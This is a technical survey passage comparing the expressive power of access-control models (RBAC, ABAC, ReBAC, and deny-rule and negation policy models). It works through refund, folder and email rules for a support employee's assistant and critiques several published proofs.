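Jin conjectures that ABACβ could serve as the most general ABAC model without such mutable attributes. The conjecture depends on his definition of an attribute, which requires the possible values to form a fixed finite set. Subjects can create new objects, so the set of objects is not fixed and an attribute cannot return an arbitrary object. A document's parent folder, which R3 needs, therefore cannot be an attribute value. Models with entity attributes do not have this restriction.

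### Roles in place of attributes

Roles can also encode attributes if every attribute has finitely many possible values. The encoding has one role for each combination of user-attribute values, and each user gets the role that matches their values. A role has permission to perform an action on an object exactly when the attribute rule would allow it for that combination. In any one state, the two systems make the same decisions.

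The construction works because a formula over finite domains is a compact way to write a list of allowed combinations. Some ABAC models use such lists directly. Biswas, Sandhu and Krishnan, in *Label-Based Access Control*, distinguish these enumerated policies from the formulas of models such as ABACα. Enumerated lists can be long. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, put the worst case at 2ⁿ roles for n yes-or-no attributes.

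R2 allows a refund if the amount is at most 100 and the currency matches the order's. It depends on the call rather than on Dana, so its roles have to stand for values in the call. Suppose that a shop trades in euros and dollars and sorts refunds into small (at most 100) and large. There are eight combinations of size, refund currency and order currency, and so eight roles. Only two of them get permission to call `issue_refund`:

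- the role for a small euro refund on a euro order
- the role for a small dollar refund on a dollar order

For each call, the system activates the matching role. A refund of 40 euros on a dollar order activates a role without the permission, so the call fails.

This gives the right decisions, but something outside RBAC has to compare the amount with 100 to choose the role. The alternative is to make each combination of order and permitted amount a separate permission, which needs no comparison at the time of the call but produces the huge lists described earlier.

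The encoding fails when a rule depends on the environment. Suppose the company allows refunds only during business hours. The time then has just two relevant values, so the encoding needs few roles, but the time changes without anyone editing an assignment. If Dana's role includes the permission at 16:59, she will still have it at 17:01 unless another process moves her to a different role. Kuhn and colleagues give time of day as an example of an attribute that pure RBAC may not support well.

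Unbounded domains cause a different problem. R2 avoids it because "small" and "large" cover all amounts. But suppose a refund may be at most the total of its order, and neither amount has an upper limit. No finite set of size bands can replace the amounts, because some band must contain two different amounts, a < b. On an order with a total of a, the rule allows a refund of a and forbids a refund of b. Both calls activate the same role, so one decision must be wrong. ABACα cannot handle unlimited amounts either, because its attribute ranges are finite, so this example separates RBAC only from more permissive definitions of ABAC.

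New entities are a problem for the role encoding even when the domains are finite at every moment. If the shop starts to accept pounds, the attribute rule "the refund's currency equals the order's" stays the same. The role encoding now has 18 combinations instead of eight, so an administrator has to create ten more roles and give one of them the permission. A program could do this automatically and make the decisions right again. This counts as expressing the rule under a notion of simulation that lets the simulating system run any number of administrative commands, but not under one that requires a single fixed policy to work for all future data.

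New objects create similar work for the administrator in ordinary RBAC, because no role has any permission on them yet. Jin uses ABACβ to define a variant in which an object's creator chooses the roles that may read it, within limits set by an architect. One limit could be v ⊆ srole(s), where v is the proposed set of reading roles. Dana's assistant could then share a new report only with roles active in its session. The variant saves the administrator work by adding a rule for object creation, which RBAC does not have.

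### Combining roles and attributes

RBAC and ABAC are each inconvenient to manage alone. Roles multiply in RBAC, and in ABAC it may take a large set of rules to work out what one employee can do. Kuhn and colleagues describe three ways to combine the two.

With dynamic roles, a front-end module reads attributes such as the time of day and either determines the user's role or selects one from a set that the user already has. The encoding of R2 above has this structure. Dynamic roles add expressive power to RBAC with fixed assignments, because decisions can depend on the time of day, but all of the added power comes from the front end. Jin, Sandhu and Krishnan point out in *RABAC* that the method assigns users to roles automatically but does not help to assign permissions to those roles. In the earlier example of patients' care teams, someone would still have to define a role for each team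 and give it access to the right records.

In an attribute-centric system, a role is one attribute among others, a name that no longer stands for a set of permissions. Such a system is ABAC with an attribute called "role", so it can express more than RBAC but adds nothing to ABAC. The administrative benefits of roles diminish as the number of other attributes grows.

In the remaining option, the role-centric one, attributes can only narrow what a role permits. If P is the set of permissions from a session's active roles and R is the set that the attribute rules allow, the session gets P ∩ R. An auditor can therefore determine from the roles alone the most a user could ever do.

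This need not limit expressive power. If an administrator gives every user a role with every permission, then P ∩ R = R and the attribute rules decide everything. A role-centric system can thus reproduce any decision that its attribute rules could make without roles, but an auditor then learns nothing from the roles. The benefit of the role-centric option is in policy management, and it lasts only while the roles are reasonably narrow.

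Kuhn and colleagues did not formalize this option. RABAC (role-centric attribute-based access control) does so by adding permission filters to the NIST standard. An architect writes Boolean filter functions over the attributes of the user and the object. Another function, TargetFilter, uses an object's attributes to select the filters that apply to it. The system starts with all permissions from the session's active roles and removes each one that fails any applicable filter.

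Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital in which every doctor has the same role. The role covers all patient records, and a filter keeps a record only if

recordof(o) ∈ doctorof(sessionowner(se)).

Here recordof(o) is the patient the record is about, and doctorof returns the patients of the doctor who owns session se. A new patient needs new attribute values but no new role. Visiting doctors from other hospitals also share a single role. Another filter limits them to accessing documents from their own projects, between 8:00 and 17:00, on a certified device. Without the filters, the hospital would need a visiting-doctor role for each project.

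RABAC can express R2 in the same way if the system stores each proposed refund as an object, with its amount, its currency and a copy of the order's currency. The support role gets permission to issue refunds, and a filter removes that permission unless the amount is at most 100 and the two currencies match. The first order in pounds then requires no change to the policy. If Dana leaves the support team, removing her support role ends her access to refunds, whatever the filters allow.

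This makes RABAC more expressive than plain RBAC when one policy has to work for all future data. It is not more expressive than ABAC as a whole. Jin lists RABAC among the variants that ABACβ covers and gives the richer formula language as the only feature RABAC needs beyond ABACα. RABAC has no environment attributes, so in the hospital example the time and the device are attributes of the doctor, and some other component has to keep them up to date.

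RABAC's pseudocode for filtering a session's permissions contains a "break" for objects to which no filter applies. Read literally, it ends the loop at the first such object and leaves every later permission unfiltered. The surrounding description makes clear that the function should only skip that object, so an implementer should follow the prose rather than the pseudocode.

### Attributes in the administration of roles

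Attributes can also control who may change the roles, while the roles alone decide access. *Attribute Based Administration of Role Based Access Control* (Ninglekhu and Krishnan, 2017) defines one model for assigning users to roles (AURA) and another for assigning permissions to roles (ARPA). In AURA, a formula uses the attributes of the administrator and the user to determine whether the administrator may assign that user to a given role. For example, a company could let managers add only permanent employees of their own department to the support role. ARPA works the same way, but uses the permission's attributes instead of the user's.

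These models change which states an RBAC system can reach, which is part of expressive power under Tripunitara and Li's definition. With the rule about permanent employees, and provided that only managers can assign the support role, a contractor could get access to `lookup_order` only after becoming a permanent employee. The models don't extend what RBAC can decide in a given state, so R1 still depends only on whether Dana is in the support role.

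Ninglekhu and Krishnan support their models, AURA and ARPA, by translating five earlier models into them, including URA97. A URA97 rule might let holders of an administrative role assign someone to roles x₄ and x₅ if that person already has x₁ and x₂. In AURA, the administrative role becomes an attribute of the administrator, and the rest of the rule becomes a formula. They also say that AURA and ARPA support features that the earlier models cannot express "intuitively", but this is a claim about convenience and does not prove greater expressive power.

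Their worked example mistranslates a condition that contains "not". The roles form a chain in which x₁ is senior to x₂ and x₂ is senior to x₃. To join x₆, a user must either lack x₁, or lack x₂ and have x₃. Under URA97, "lacks x₂" means that the user has neither x₂ nor any role senior to it. The AURA formula requires only that the user lack at least one of those roles. A user assigned directly to x₁ and to no other role fails the original condition, because x₁ is senior to x₂, but passes the translated one, so an administrator could make an assignment that URA97 forbids. Changing "some role" to "every role" in the formula fixes the error.

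The models also leave out changes to the role hierarchy, so they do not cover all of ARBAC97. AURA can assign a role to a set of users at once, such as everyone in an administrative unit. But if its only operations are "assign" and "revoke", AURA, like ARBAC97, cannot transfer a file's ownership in one step.

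## Constructions that turn relationships into attributes and back

R3 lets Dana's assistant read a document if Dana is a viewer of any folder above it, but ABACα's attributes cannot return a document's parent folder. Ahmed and colleagues found conflicting claims in the literature about whether attributes in general have this weakness. One was that attributes can encode relationships, so ABAC includes ReBAC. This is easy to see for direct relationships, since an attribute called "friend" can return a user's friends. The other was that indirect relationships, such as friend of a friend, give ReBAC something ABAC lacks. Their 2017 comparison shows that whether ABAC includes ReBAC depends on what an attribute may return.

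### Two families of models

Entity attributes, such as parent(`limits.txt`), return one entity or a set of entities, while non-entity attributes return ordinary values. Whether an attribute is an entity attribute depends on what the designer chooses to represent as entities. For example, "works at" is an entity attribute if the system represents organisations as entities, but not if it only stores their names. A structured attribute returns a tuple. If Alice assigned Bob to supervise Project1, assignedBy(Bob) can return (Project1, supervises, Alice).

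An attribute has a finite domain if its set of possible values never grows, and an infinite domain if it does. Entity attributes have infinite domains whenever the system can create new entities. Ahmed and colleagues assume that all non-entity attributes, including time and location, have finite domains.

The simplest ReBAC model in their comparison has only nodes and labelled edges. Richer models add attributes to the nodes, the edges or both. The ABAC models differ in which kinds of attribute they allow. Seven of the eight theorems compare a model from one family with a model from the other:

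| ABAC model | ReBAC model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entity attributes only | Nodes and edges only | Incomparable |
| Entity attributes only | Nodes and edges only | Equivalent |
| Entity and non-entity attributes | Adds node attributes | Equivalent |
| Entity attributes only | Adds edge attributes | ReBAC more expressive |
| Structured entity attributes | Adds edge attributes | ABAC more expressive |
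| Structured attributes of both kinds | Adds node and edge attributes | ABAC more expressive |
| Structured attributes of both kinds | Adds structured node and edge attributes | Equivalent |

The equivalences hold because an entity attribute and a labelled edge can record the same fact. If parent(d) = f, the graph has an edge labelled "parent" from d to f. ABAC needs a tuple to represent an attribute of an edge, because the representation must identify the edge as well as give the value.

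The remaining theorem is that finite-domain ABAC cannot encode a graph whose nodes change. According to the proof sketch, the attributes' ranges would have to grow without limit. A counting argument makes this more precise. Suppose that a document can have only K combinations of attribute values, and that the system creates K + 1 folders, each with one document and its own single viewer. Two of the documents must then have identical attribute values, so any rule based on those values treats them alike, even though each folder's viewer should be able to read only the document in that folder. This problem does not arise if only the edges change, because each change to an edge becomes a change to an attribute value.

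Ahmed (2017), in *Expressive Power, Safety and Cloud Implementation*, showed that the safety problem is decidable for ABACα but undecidable for an extension with infinite-domain entity attributes.

### Chained lookups and stored answers

Ahmed and colleagues describe two ways to encode an indirect relationship. Attribute composition chains several lookups when a request arrives, as in friend(owner(photo)). A composite attribute stores the answer in advance, for example as friendOfOwner(photo), so the rule needs only one lookup.

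The difference is easy to count for R3. Suppose that the Support folder contains 10 folders, each of these contains 10 subfolders, and each subfolder contains 10 documents. There are 111 folders and 1,000 documents in total, and every document has three folders above it. Let parent(x) be the folder that directly contains x, and viewers(f) the set of users who are viewers of folder f. With attribute composition, user u may read document d if at least one of these conditions holds:

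- u ∈ viewers(parent(d))
- u ∈ viewers(parent(parent(d)))
- u ∈ viewers(parent(parent(parent(d))))

If the policy engine reuses each folder it finds, a request takes at most six lookups, three for parents and three for viewers. It takes two if Dana is a viewer of the document's own subfolder, and six whenever access is refused. If an administrator moves one of the 10 main folders from Support to a separate folder called Archive, the system makes one update, to that folder's parent.

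Alternatively, each document could have a composite attribute, allViewers(d), that contains every viewer of any folder above it. A request then takes one lookup. But moving a folder to Archive changes this attribute for all 100 documents in the folder, so the system makes 101 updates. Removing Dana from the viewers of Support can take as many as 1,001 updates.

Ahmed and colleagues conjecture that a mixture of the two would work best for most systems. In their example, a stored attribute that covers two steps can cover four if the rule applies it twice. For R3, the system could store allViewers for folders but not for documents, and test whether u ∈ allViewers(parent(d)).

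| Encoding of R3 | Lookups per request | Updates when the folder moves | Updates when Dana stops being a viewer of Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute composition | up to 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Composite attribute on documents | 1 | 101 | up to 1,001 |
| Composite attribute on folders | 2 | 12 | up to 112 |

Chained lookups take little work here because everything has only one parent. If a user has 200 friends, finding the friends of those friends takes 201 lookups, and the number rises quickly with further steps. Rizvi and Fong (2016), in *Interoperability of Relationship- and Role-Based Access Control*, tested rules on a graph in which each patient had an average of about 18 outgoing "agent" edges. They estimated that adding three steps along such edges could multiply the work by 18³, or 5,832.

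The three conditions for R3 also stop working if someone moves a folder one level deeper, because no rule with a fixed number of lookups covers every folder tree. A composite attribute can cover any depth if the program that updates it follows parent links to the top, but that program is doing the part of R3 that the ABAC rule cannot.

Stored answers can also become wrong when more than one path leads to them. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, Alice is friends with Amy and Carol, who are both friends with John. If the system stores only friendOfFriend(Alice) = {John}, a simple update would delete John when he and Amy stop being friends, although Carol still connects him to Alice. Storing the paths, as {Amy.John, Carol.John}, lets the system delete only the broken one. R3 has the same problem if Dana is a viewer of both Support and a folder inside it. Removing her as a viewer of the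 inner folder must not remove her from allViewers, because she still has access through Support. The system could also recompute the answer from the direct relationships, but this takes more work for each change.

Delayed updates can also leave access open. If an administrator moves a folder to Archive because Dana should no longer see its contents, her assistant can still read any document not yet updated, unless the system makes all 101 updates in one transaction.

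### What a full proof would add

All eight theorems have only proof sketches. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to use Tripunitara and Li's framework because it requires a detailed formal specification of each model, and its results apply only to those models. Ahmed repeats the comparison in a dissertation and calls it "semi-formal", although a later chapter uses state-matching reductions to compare ABACα with another attribute-based model.

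A full proof of equivalence would have to specify the states, queries and permitted changes of both models, then give a state-matching reduction from every scheme in each model to some scheme in the other.

The missing details could affect the results. The comparison excludes policy languages by design, so it shows that both models can store the same facts but not that every rule in one has a translation in the other. A condition such as "at any depth" in R3 could be lost. The conference paper's sketch for the equivalence of entity attributes and plain graphs also restricts graph policies to direct relationships when it encodes ABAC as ReBAC, which does not fit an ABAC model that can chain attributes. The dissertation drops the restriction but does not add an argument for longer chains.

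State changes are another difficulty. The simplest ReBAC model allows undirected edges, so if Alice and Bob stop being friends, the system deletes one edge. In the ABAC encoding, it has to remove Bob from friend(Alice) and Alice from friend(Bob). If it makes these changes one at a time, only one of them has the other in their friend attribute after the first change, and no undirected graph matches that state. Transferring file ownership caused the same problem in ARBAC97. In the ABAC encoding, a command that updates both attributes at once would solve it.

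A proof that one model is strictly more expressive must rule out every encoding, not just the obvious one. The sketch for structured entity attributes and edge attributes relies on tuples inside other tuples, but the paper's assumptions define a structured attribute as a tuple of single values and sets. The claim that edge attributes add power to entity attributes is also open to doubt. Bob's assignment to Project1 could become a node with edges to Bob, Project1 and Alice, which would record who made the assignment without edge attributes. Some of the strict orderings in the table may therefore not hold if an encoding can introduce new entities.

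### Attribute values as nodes

The same technique can encode ordinary attributes as relationships. Each possible value becomes a node, and each entity gets an edge to its value. If Dana's department is Support, the graph has an edge labelled "department" from Dana to the Support node. Crampton and Sellwood noted in *Path Conditions and Principal Matching* (2014) that the assignment relations of RBAC can be represented in a graph as a single type of relationship. For R1, one "assigned" edge could lead from Dana to the support role and another from the role to `lookup_order`, which makes the path condition assigned ; assigned.

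This encoding casts doubt on the result that non-entity attributes and plain graphs are incomparable. The proof sketch contains an argument that non-entity attributes cannot encode relationships, but none that graphs cannot encode non-entity attributes. If attribute values may be nodes, a graph can store any finite-domain attribute, which suggests that plain graphs are strictly more expressive.

Value nodes work well for equality tests. R2 allows a refund only if its currency matches the order's. If the system adds each proposed refund to the graph, their currencies match when the "currency" edges of the refund and the order lead to the same node. When the shop starts to accept pounds, the graph needs one new node and the rule does not change, whereas the role encoding needed ten new roles.

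The limit on the amount is harder, because separate nodes for 40 and 100 don't show which is larger, so the graph must also store their order. Amounts from 0.01 to 100.00 need 10,000 nodes. If a "next" edge joins each amount to the one above it, the path from 40.00 to 100.00 has 6,000 edges. Joining every smaller amount directly to every larger one would reduce each path to a single edge, but would need almost 50 million edges. For R2 alone, 10,000 edges from the permitted amounts to a "within limit" node would be enough, but raising the limit to 150 would require 5,000 more nodes and 5,000 more edges.

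If a refund may be as large as its order and orders have no maximum, no graph prepared in advance can contain every amount. The system would have to insert each new amount at the right place in the chain, which requires comparing numbers outside the graph. An attribute rule can make this comparison directly. In Ahmed's version of ABACα, for example, attribute values can be ordered and formulas can use < and ≤, although the domains are still finite.

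A practical alternative keeps numbers as node attributes and uses edges only for relationships. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a single man on a dating site may contact a single woman only if a short chain of his female friends connects them and she is at least two years younger. The chain is a path condition, and the age rule compares attributes. Some systems based on Zanzibar, Google's relationship-based authorisation system, instead attach conditions to stored relationships.

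### Roles and relationships in one system

Existing software often has RBAC, so developers who add relationship-based rules have to combine the two. *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS* (Rizvi, Fong and colleagues, 2015) does this for an open-source medical records system. OpenMRS could restrict a patient's records to doctors, but not to that patient's own doctor. The modified version checks RBAC and ReBAC separately and allows a request only if both permit it.

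This system derives some relationships from attributes it already stores. For example, when a rule depends on a record's owner, a small piece of code looks up the owner in the existing data and returns it as an edge. Because the system doesn't store a separate "owner" edge for each record, it has no second copy that could become out of date.

Rizvi and Fong went further and embedded RBAC in ReBAC. Their model has principals like Crampton and Sellwood's, whose membership can depend on the requested object, and demarcations, which are groups of permissions. The embedding has two steps:

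- For each role r, create a principal whose members are the users assigned to r, whatever the object.
- For each role r, create a demarcation with the permissions of r, and assign it to that principal. If r₁ is senior to r₂, the demarcation for r₁ inherits the permissions of the one for r₂.

Each user then has the same permissions as in hierarchical RBAC. The embedding translates a single state, without sessions or rules for changing roles.

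Whether the embedding makes the same decisions as RBAC also depends on how the system combines permissions, because some OpenMRS functions require several at once. Under "liberal-grant" semantics, the system pools the permissions from all of a user's principals, just as RBAC pools those from all of a user's roles. Under "strict-grant" semantics, one principal must supply every required permission, so a user with two roles that each supply half of them would pass the check in RBAC but fail it in the embedding.

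Once roles and relationships are both principals, rules can connect them. A patient's family doctor can inherit the permissions of the general practitioner role. A prerequisite can require the doctor role of anyone who uses a "supervisor" relationship to justify access. For Dana's assistant, a similar prerequisite could make her viewer relationships count only while she is in the support role.

Two principals, such as "specialist" and "family doctor", can also be mutually exclusive. The system looks for any compatible set of a clinician's principals that supplies the required permissions, so a clinician who is both still gets access if either principal is sufficient alone. The exclusion blocks access only when the request needs permissions from both.

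Rizvi and Fong proved that finding a compatible set is NP-complete; the mutual exclusions alone make it this hard. In their tests on a graph of 1.6 million nodes, however, each search for a compatible set took about a tenth of a millisecond or less, and searching the graph took much longer. They compared "eager" evaluation, which checks every relationship first, with "lazy" evaluation, which finds a promising set of principals and checks only the relationships in that set. In the 500 tests that were slowest for eager evaluation, it made about 161 relationship checks per request, compared with 14 for lazy evaluation. At 7 milliseconds per check, those take roughly 1.1 seconds and 0.1 seconds.

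The tests used randomly generated policies with only ten distinct relationship rules, so they do not show how hard a real hospital's policies would be. Both methods save time by caching the results of relationship checks, but only within a single request. The cache therefore cannot preserve access that an administrator removed before the request arrived, whereas a composite attribute can.

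## Exact results on negation, deny rules and conflict resolution

A policy engine has to combine the results of its conditions into one decision, whether those conditions concern attributes or paths. Some engines let a rule test that a condition is false. Others have deny rules, so they need a way to resolve conflicts with permit rules. Masoumzadeh and colleagues determine exactly which policies six such designs can express. Their theorems apply to both ABAC and ReBAC.

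### An order on situations

For n conditions, Masoumzadeh and colleagues call each of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false a condition minterm. They write m₁ ≤ m₂ if every condition that is true in m₁ is also true in m₂.

The minterms of three conditions correspond to the corners of a cube standing on one corner. All three conditions are false at the bottom corner. Above that are three corners where one condition is true, then three where two are true, and all three are true at the top corner. Moving up an edge changes one condition from false to true.

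Four kinds of set matter when describing which minterms a policy permits:

- An **upward-closed** set contains everything above each of its members.
- A **downward-closed** set contains everything below each of its members.
- A **convex** set has no gaps. If it contains m₁ and m₃, and m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃, it also contains m₂.
- A **co-convex** set is one whose complement is convex.

The policy "permit if c₁ is true" covers four corners of the cube and is upward-closed. The policy "permit if c₁ is true and c₃ is false" covers two corners and is convex, but it is not upward-closed because making c₃ true removes access. Every upward-closed or downward-closed set is both convex and co-convex.

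### Six models and what they express

Every rule in the six models joins its conditions with "and". A rule can also have the expression "true", in which case it applies to every request. In the names below, DD and DP stand for default deny and default permit, and DO, PO and FA stand for deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable.

| Model | Can rules test that a condition is false? | Rule decisions | If no rule applies | If rules conflict | Sets it can express |
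|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | yes | permit only | deny | no conflicts arise | all |
| DDFA | no | permit and deny | deny | the first applicable rule decides | all |
| DDDO | no | permit and deny | deny | deny | exactly the convex sets |
| DPPO | no | permit and deny | permit | permit | exactly the co-convex sets |
| DDPO | no | permit and deny | deny | permit | exactly the upward-closed sets |
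| DPDO | no | permit and deny | permit | deny | exactly the downward-closed sets |

The result for Negation is immediate because a policy can have one permit rule for each permitted minterm. DDFA needs a more involved construction because its rules cannot require a condition to be false. The construction orders the minterms from most true conditions to fewest and gives each a rule that names only its true conditions. A request may match several rules, but the first match is always the rule for its own minterm, because every other matching rule names fewer conditions and comes later.

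Deleting all the deny rules in DDPO changes no decisions, and neither does deleting all the permit rules in DPDO. Deny rules add no expressive power to Negation, which can already express every policy. Allowing "or" inside a rule adds no expressive power to any of the six models, because an administrator can split the rule into several with the same decision. In a first-applicable list, the new rules have to stay next to each other.

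The conflict strategy affects which policies can be expressed. Three conditions allow 2⁸ = 256 policies. DDDO and DPPO can each express 101 of these and they share 38, so neither can express the remaining 92. With only two conditions, at least one of the two strategies can express any given policy.

### Why deny-overrides gives exactly the convex sets

The proof for DDDO has two directions. For the first, let P be the set of minterms in which some permit rule applies, and D the set in which some deny rule applies. The policy permits P \ D, the minterms in P but not in D. A rule with only positive conditions still applies when more conditions become true, so P and D are both upward-closed.

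Let m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃, with m₁ and m₃ in P \ D. Since m₁ is in P, so is m₂. If m₂ were in D, then m₃ would be too, but m₃ is not in D. So m₂ is in P \ D, and the policy is convex.

For the other direction, let X be any convex set. Define two more sets:

- X↑ contains every minterm that is at or above some member of X.
- Y contains every minterm that is not at or below any member of X.

Both are upward-closed, and X = X↑ \ Y. Every member of X is in X↑ and not in Y. Conversely, if a minterm z is in X↑ but not in Y, some member of X is at or below z and some member is at or above it, so z is in X because X is convex (it has no gaps). The published proof leaves this use of convexity implicit.

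An upward-closed set needs one rule for each of its minimal members, and each rule requires the conditions that are true at that member. Permit rules for X↑ and deny rules for Y, written this way, give a DDDO policy that permits exactly X.

### An email rule that deny-overrides cannot express

R4 allows Dana's assistant to email customer data only to an approved domain. Let c₁ mean "the message carries customer data" and c₂ "the recipient's domain is approved". The policy should refuse an email only if c₁ is true and c₂ is false:

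| Customer data (c₁) | Approved domain (c₂) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | permit |
| yes | no | deny |
| no | yes | permit |
| yes | yes | permit |

R4 permits an ordinary message to an unapproved domain, denies it once customer data is added, and permits it again once the domain is approved. The permitted set therefore has a gap, so no DDDO policy can express R4 with these two conditions. An engineer limited to DDDO could instead allow email only to approved domains or forbid customer data in all email. Both rules are safe, but they block some email that R4 allows.

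R4 denies only one minterm, and a single minterm is a convex set, so R4 is co-convex and DPPO can express it. The DPPO policy has a deny rule for c₁ and a permit rule for c₂, and the permit rule overrides the deny rule when both apply. With negation, the policy needs two permit rules, one for "not c₁" and one for c₂. In DDFA, the list is "permit if c₂", "deny if c₁", "permit if true".

DDDO can also express R4 if the engine offers a condition d, meaning "the recipient's domain is not approved". One rule permits everything, and another denies if c₁ and d are both true. Replacing c₂ with d flips the diagram along one axis, which removes the gap. The theorem about DDDO therefore depends on which conditions the engine offers, and an engineer who can add conditions may not need a different engine.

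An ordinary message to an unapproved domain makes both c₁ and c₂ false, and any exact version of R4 must permit it. The name "default deny" is therefore misleading here, though default deny is often the safer choice.

R5 can have the same problem. It forbids a session that has read a confidential document from sending email outside the company. One deny rule is enough if the engine can test for an outside recipient. If the engine can test only for an inside recipient, R5 has the same four decisions as R4. R1, R2 and R3 do not have this problem because each permits access when one or more positive conditions hold.

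### Negated conditions against deny rules

The earlier *On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations* (Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran, 2022) also covers changes to the policy. In its schemes, an administrator can add a rule, delete a rule or change the truth value of a condition. It uses Tripunitara and Li's state-matching reductions and concludes that negated conditions are strictly more expressive than deny rules.

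Their counterexample permits access exactly when an odd number of three conditions are true. On any path from the bottom of the cube to the top, the decisions are deny, permit, deny, permit. This pattern is neither convex nor co-convex, so none of DDDO, DPPO, DDPO and DPDO can express it. Iyer and colleagues instead prove this by deriving a contradiction from each combination of default and conflict strategy, without using convexity.

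They did not consider first-applicable lists, which can express this policy with seven rules:

- Permit if all three conditions are true.
- Deny if c₁ and c₂ are true, with similar rules for the other two pairs.
- Permit if c₁ is true, with similar rules for c₂ and c₃.

The finding therefore applies only to deny rules under an overriding strategy. It also assumes that both schemes have the same conditions. Otherwise, the deny scheme could use new conditions such as "c₂ is false".

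To translate a DDDO policy into Negation, Iyer and colleagues add the opposite of every deny rule to each permit rule. One rule can then become several. Suppose a policy permits if a is true, permits if b is true, and denies if c and d are both true. Its translation has four permit rules:

- a and not c
- a and not d
- b and not c
- b and not d

If the administrator deletes the original permit rule for a, the simulation has to delete the first two of these. When it has deleted only the first, the policy permits a request where just a is true, denies one where a and d are true, and permits one where a, b and d are true. No DDDO policy makes all three decisions, so none matches this intermediate state, although a state-matching reduction requires one. Iyer and colleagues note that such edits must keep the rules in the right form, but they don't give the details. The simulation needs a command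 that changes several rules at once, or a more careful order of edits.

Their survey lists ABACα among the models with negated conditions, so it can combine its conditions in every possible way, although its formulas have no deny rules. By contrast, Masoumzadeh and colleagues classify Crampton and Sellwood's path-based model as having only positive conditions, with a choice of defaults and conflict strategies. Administrators who choose different settings for that model may be able to express different policies.

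### Converting one policy

A company that changes policy engines needs to know only whether the new engine can express its own policy, not whether it can express everything the old one could. Masoumzadeh and colleagues call this the convertibility problem.

Testing whether a policy converts from one of the four weaker models to another takes polynomial time. For example, a DDDO policy with a deny rule always refuses a request for which every condition is true, but a DDPO policy that permits at least one request also permits that one. So a DDDO policy converts to DDPO only if it has no deny rules or permits nothing, and a program can check both quickly.

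Converting from Negation to any of the four weaker models is harder. Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a conversion is possible is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer has a short proof, such as three minterms that reveal a gap, but no known method finds the answer efficiently in every case.

The hardness proof for DDDO starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula Ψ, written as an "or" of "ands", is true under every assignment of truth values. It adds two new conditions, c₁ and c₂, and builds a Negation policy that permits access if c₁ and c₂ are both true, if both are false, or if Ψ is true. If Ψ is always true, the policy permits everything and is convex. If some assignment makes Ψ false, then under that assignment the policy permits when both new conditions are false, denies when only c₁ is true, and permits when both are true, so it is not convex. A fast test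 for convertibility would therefore quickly decide whether Ψ is always true, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

Masoumzadeh and colleagues state the same complexity for DDFA, because it has the same expressive power as Negation. This does not follow, since their translation into DDFA can create 2ⁿ rules. In fact, there is a polynomial test for DDFA. Suppose a list has a gap, so that it permits m₁, denies m₂ and permits m₃, where m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rules that decide these cases. Now consider three smaller minterms:

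- one where only the conditions in r₁ are true
- one where only those in r₁ and r₂ are true
- one where only those in r₁, r₂ and r₃ are true

Each replacement has no true conditions beyond those of the minterm it replaces, so no earlier rule can apply and the same rule still determines the decision. A program can therefore find any gap by trying every choice of three rules. Similar tests work for DPPO, DDPO and DPDO. Two models can thus express the same policies but differ in how easy those policies are to analyse.

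The hard case may still be manageable in practice. Ruiz, Narendran and colleagues (2024), in *Converting Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, test whether a Negation policy has a DDDO equivalent by querying a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a formula. They report that an off-the-shelf solver made this feasible on policies from several domains. One reason to convert is that people often find deny rules easier to understand than negated conditions in a large policy.

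### Policies with more than two decisions

In each of the six models, a single list of rules permits or denies a request. Organisations often combine smaller policies instead, some of which may not apply to a given request. For example, a shop's finance and security teams might each write a policy for `issue_refund`. The finance policy might allow a refund that the security policy denies or does not cover.

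*Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Williams, 2017) studies languages that combine the results 1 (allow), 0 (deny) and ⊥ (not applicable). Some languages add ⊤ for a conflict, so that a later step can decide how to handle it.

A language is functionally complete if its operators can reproduce every decision table. It is canonically complete if an author can also write any such policy in a standard form directly from the table, much as one turns a truth table into an "or" of "ands". The difference is practical. PTaCL, a research language with three decisions, is functionally complete but not canonically complete. Permit-overrides in PTaCL is

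(d ∨ ~d′) ∧ (~d ∨ d′),

where d and d′ are the decisions of the two sub-policies and the symbols are PTaCL's own three-valued operators. An author would be unlikely to find this formula by inspecting the table. A variant with different operators, PTaCL(E), is canonically complete, whereas XACML is not even functionally complete.

PBel, a language with four decisions, is functionally complete, but Crampton and Williams prove that it is not canonically complete. They order the decisions by how much information they contain, with ⊥ at the bottom, ⊤ at the top, and 0 and 1 side by side between them. The standard form may use only the least upper bound and greatest lower bound in this order, together with operators that act on one decision. PBel has only one such operator, which swaps 0 and 1 and leaves ⊥ and ⊤ unchanged. All three operations return ⊥ when every input is ⊥, so the standard form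 cannot express "allow the refund if the security policy does not apply", although a longer PBel policy can.

Their solution adds operators that permute the four decisions. For example, three permutations that all send ⊥ to 1 can be combined into an operator that turns ⊥ into 1 and everything else into ⊥. The first permutation also sends 0 to ⊥, the second sends 1 to ⊥, and the third sends ⊤ to ⊥. The operator returns the greatest lower bound of their results, which is 1 for the input ⊥, because all three give 1, and ⊥ for any other input, because at least one gives ⊥. Two permutations and the greatest lower bound are enough to generate every operator the standard form needs.

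### Dependent conditions and the content of a condition

The results for the six models assume that all 2ⁿ minterms are possible, but real conditions are often related. A refund of at most 50 is also a refund of at most 100, so the minterm in which only the first condition is true never occurs. A policy needs to be right only for minterms that can occur, so a weaker model may be enough.

Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2021), in *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis of Rule-Based Access Control*, give an example from a university:

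- c₁ means that the student has taken the course before.
- c₂ means that the student is currently enrolled in it.
- c₃ means that the coursework is restricted to current students.

The policy permits access if c₂ is true, or if c₁ is true and c₃ is false. A former student can read unrestricted coursework, loses access if the coursework becomes restricted, and regains access by enrolling again. This loss and return of access is a gap, so DDDO cannot express the policy.

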